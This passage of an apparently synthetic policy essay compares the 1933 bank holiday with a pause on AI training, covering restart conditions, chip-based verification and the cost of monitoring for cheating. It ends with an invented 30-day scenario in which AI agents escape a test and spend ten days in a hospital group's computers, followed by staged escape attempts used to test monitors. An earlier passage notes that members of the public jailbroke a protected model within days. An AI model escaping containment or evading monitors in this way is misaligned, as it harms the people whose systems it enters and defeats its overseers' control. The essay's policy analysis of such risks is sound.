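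| Countries have set up one global AI project | Medium | High | They may never agree to it |
| Safety research and public preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Experts disagree about what is enough |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show the main difficulty, that the most accurate of the four conditions is the hardest to check. Finke describes a trial meant to measure one part of safety directly. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A test like this gives a clear result, but a pass depends heavily on how many people tried and for how long.

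For a short halt after an incident, officials could require only that each developer fix whatever went wrong before resuming. AISI did this on a small scale. After its August incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes to make before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designed the tests. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most of its work. AISI judged its own progress, which would not be acceptable for a company with money at stake, but anyone with access could check whether it had made the changes.

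In 1933, many banks got a licence to reopen only because they could borrow emergency cash. Officials could likewise license an AI model of doubtful safety if the company's controls were strong enough to contain it. But emergency cash could pay depositors at any bank, while controls that contain one model may not contain a more capable one.

Mistakes could also do far more harm. If officials licensed an unsound bank by accident in 1933, the government could cover its losses. Suppose officials license five AI developers, and each licence has a 2 percent chance of being a catastrophic mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. An error rate that was tolerable for thousands of small banks could be far too high for a few AI companies.

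### Restarting in stages

The order in which banks reopened depended mainly on location, but Ogden Mills's original idea of opening the strongest first would suit AI better. Developers could resume small training runs first, then improvements to existing models, and then their largest runs if the earlier stages had gone well. Developers that resumed late would probably lose customers, as banks that reopened late lost deposits. This would give companies a reason both to prepare for the examination and to lobby against it.

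Roosevelt had a reason to sound more certain than he was, because doubts about the licensed banks could have restarted the run. A president explaining an AI halt would have much less excuse, because a model's safety does not depend on public confidence, and could admit what investigators do not know.

A fixed end date for every AI developer would let unsafe developers restart with the rest, just as a fixed date for every bank would have let unsound banks reopen. Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year term for an international agreement, partly because countries are more likely to sign an agreement they can leave. During those years, a new organisation would propose conditions for easing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it, and a country could withdraw sooner on four months' notice. The risk is that disagreement among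 negotiators could end the limits before AI has become safer.

### Checking for secret training

In 1933 anyone could see whether a bank was open, but a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one answering customers' questions. Most plans for verifying a pause therefore depend on tracking the chips.

*The Closing Window* describes such a system. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, monitor how data centres used their chips, and allow new chips to go only to monitored sites. They would also restrict research that made the limit less effective, such as work on better ways to spread training across many sites.

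The limit can apply to the total computation in a run or to the speed of the machines, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. The difference matters because a cluster half as fast can finish the same run in twice the time. Inspectors can estimate speed by counting chips, but to check a total they need to know what the chips have been doing.

Much of the technology needed to verify a pause is not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals rely on meters built into chips and on cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, and neither yet exists in a form governments could depend on. Research into better training methods is even harder to detect because some of it needs few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including whistleblowers,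 search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready for use.

The difficulty grows with the length of the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop, one of them six months behind. If the follower cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's progress. But both countries keep adding chips during the halt, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating after two years would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

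The other country then has less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would be a serious problem for a long halt but would hardly matter over 30 days.

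### Where the comparison breaks down

Reassurance can end a run on a sound bank, but it cannot make a dangerous AI model safe. Such a model is more like the insolvent banks of 1933, which needed new capital or had to be shut because reassurance could not restore their missing assets. Beliefs do affect the race between developers, who hurry partly for fear that others will. Credible inspections could ease that fear, even though they would not change any model.

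Roosevelt's plan did not require foreign banks to close, but AI developers work in several countries. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American companies stopped for 30 days and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would lose at most about one month of that lead, and probably less because Chinese developers would have less new American work to copy. That loss would be worth accepting after a serious incident, though a long halt would still need an agreement with China.

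Bankers also had little reason to break the closure, whereas an AI developer that trained in secret might gain an advantage over its competitors. A financial closure can work despite some evasion, as the small street market of 1914 showed, but one secret training run could defeat the purpose of an AI pause. Several company leaders have said they would slow down if others did too, so many developers might comply willingly if they could see that their competitors had stopped. Inspection is therefore much more important for an AI pause than it was in 1933.

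Finally, most banks could reopen within a week, whereas making advanced AI safe could take years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers a halt lasting decades. But the first week of the bank holiday settled only the easier cases, and thousands of banks waited months for a decision. In an AI halt, regulators could similarly decide within a few weeks which companies had adequate controls, and keep restricting the others for longer.

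Gan's model, which gives a rough idea of what a month could achieve, multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by e⁻ˢ, where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to S, which reduces the danger by about 8 percent. If developers moved all the computing they use for capability research to safety during the halt, safety's share of computing would rise from 5 to 55 percent. Gan assumes that half of learning depends on the square root of that share, so safety research would go 0.5 + 0.5 × √11, or about 2.16, times as fast, and the month would reduce the danger by about 17 percent. Most of the danger would remain even on these hopeful assumptions, so a 30-day halt makes sense for repairing a specific failure but not for making AI safe in general.

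### A 30-day halt, as an illustration

In this invented scenario, Congress has already passed a halt law, five American companies train the largest models, and outside evaluators work at all five. On a Sunday, Company A reports that its agents escaped from a test and spent ten days inside a hospital group's computers. Company B then finds signs of similar behaviour in its own records.

| Day | What happens |
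|---|---|
| 1 | At 1 a.m. all large training runs stop, and no company may release a new model. Existing services continue, except those using the two models involved. |
| 2 | Each company declares its data centres and recent training runs. Officials publish exceptions for security repairs and small safety experiments. |
| 3 | The President explains the halt, says what investigators do not yet know, and gives dates for the next decisions. The government informs China and asks it to stop large runs too. |
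| 4–9 | Investigators reconstruct the escape. The other companies search their records for similar behaviour. |
| 10 | Officials publish three conditions for resuming: agents in tests cannot reach the internet, live monitors can stop them within minutes, and the company can account for all its large computing jobs. |
| 11–13 | Companies repair their controls. Evaluators begin staging 60 escape attempts at each company to test its monitors. |
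| 14 | Evaluators at Company D find a large job missing from its declaration. The company says it belonged to a customer. |
| 15–19 | Evaluators finish the staged escapes and report to officials. |
| 20 | Companies C and E meet all three conditions and restart medium-sized runs. |
| 25 | C and E restart their largest runs after five days without an alarm. B passes and restarts medium-sized ones. |
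| 30 | The general halt ends, and B restarts its largest runs. A stays under an individual order until its monitors pass, and D until it accounts for the missing job. |

D may be telling the truth. If so, poor records have prolonged its halt, and the law should entitle it to a quick hearing. But if officials let D restart on its word alone, every other company would learn that it could leave a job off the list.

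The monitoring test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if C's monitors caught all 60 staged escapes, they could easily miss a few percent of attempts, because a monitor that misses 5 percent would still catch all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). A real agent might also try something the evaluators had not thought of.

The riskiest decision comes on day 25, when C and E resume training models that may become more capable than any the evaluators have tested. The evaluators would have to repeat their tests as each model improved, and officials would need the power to stop a single run without halting the whole industry again.
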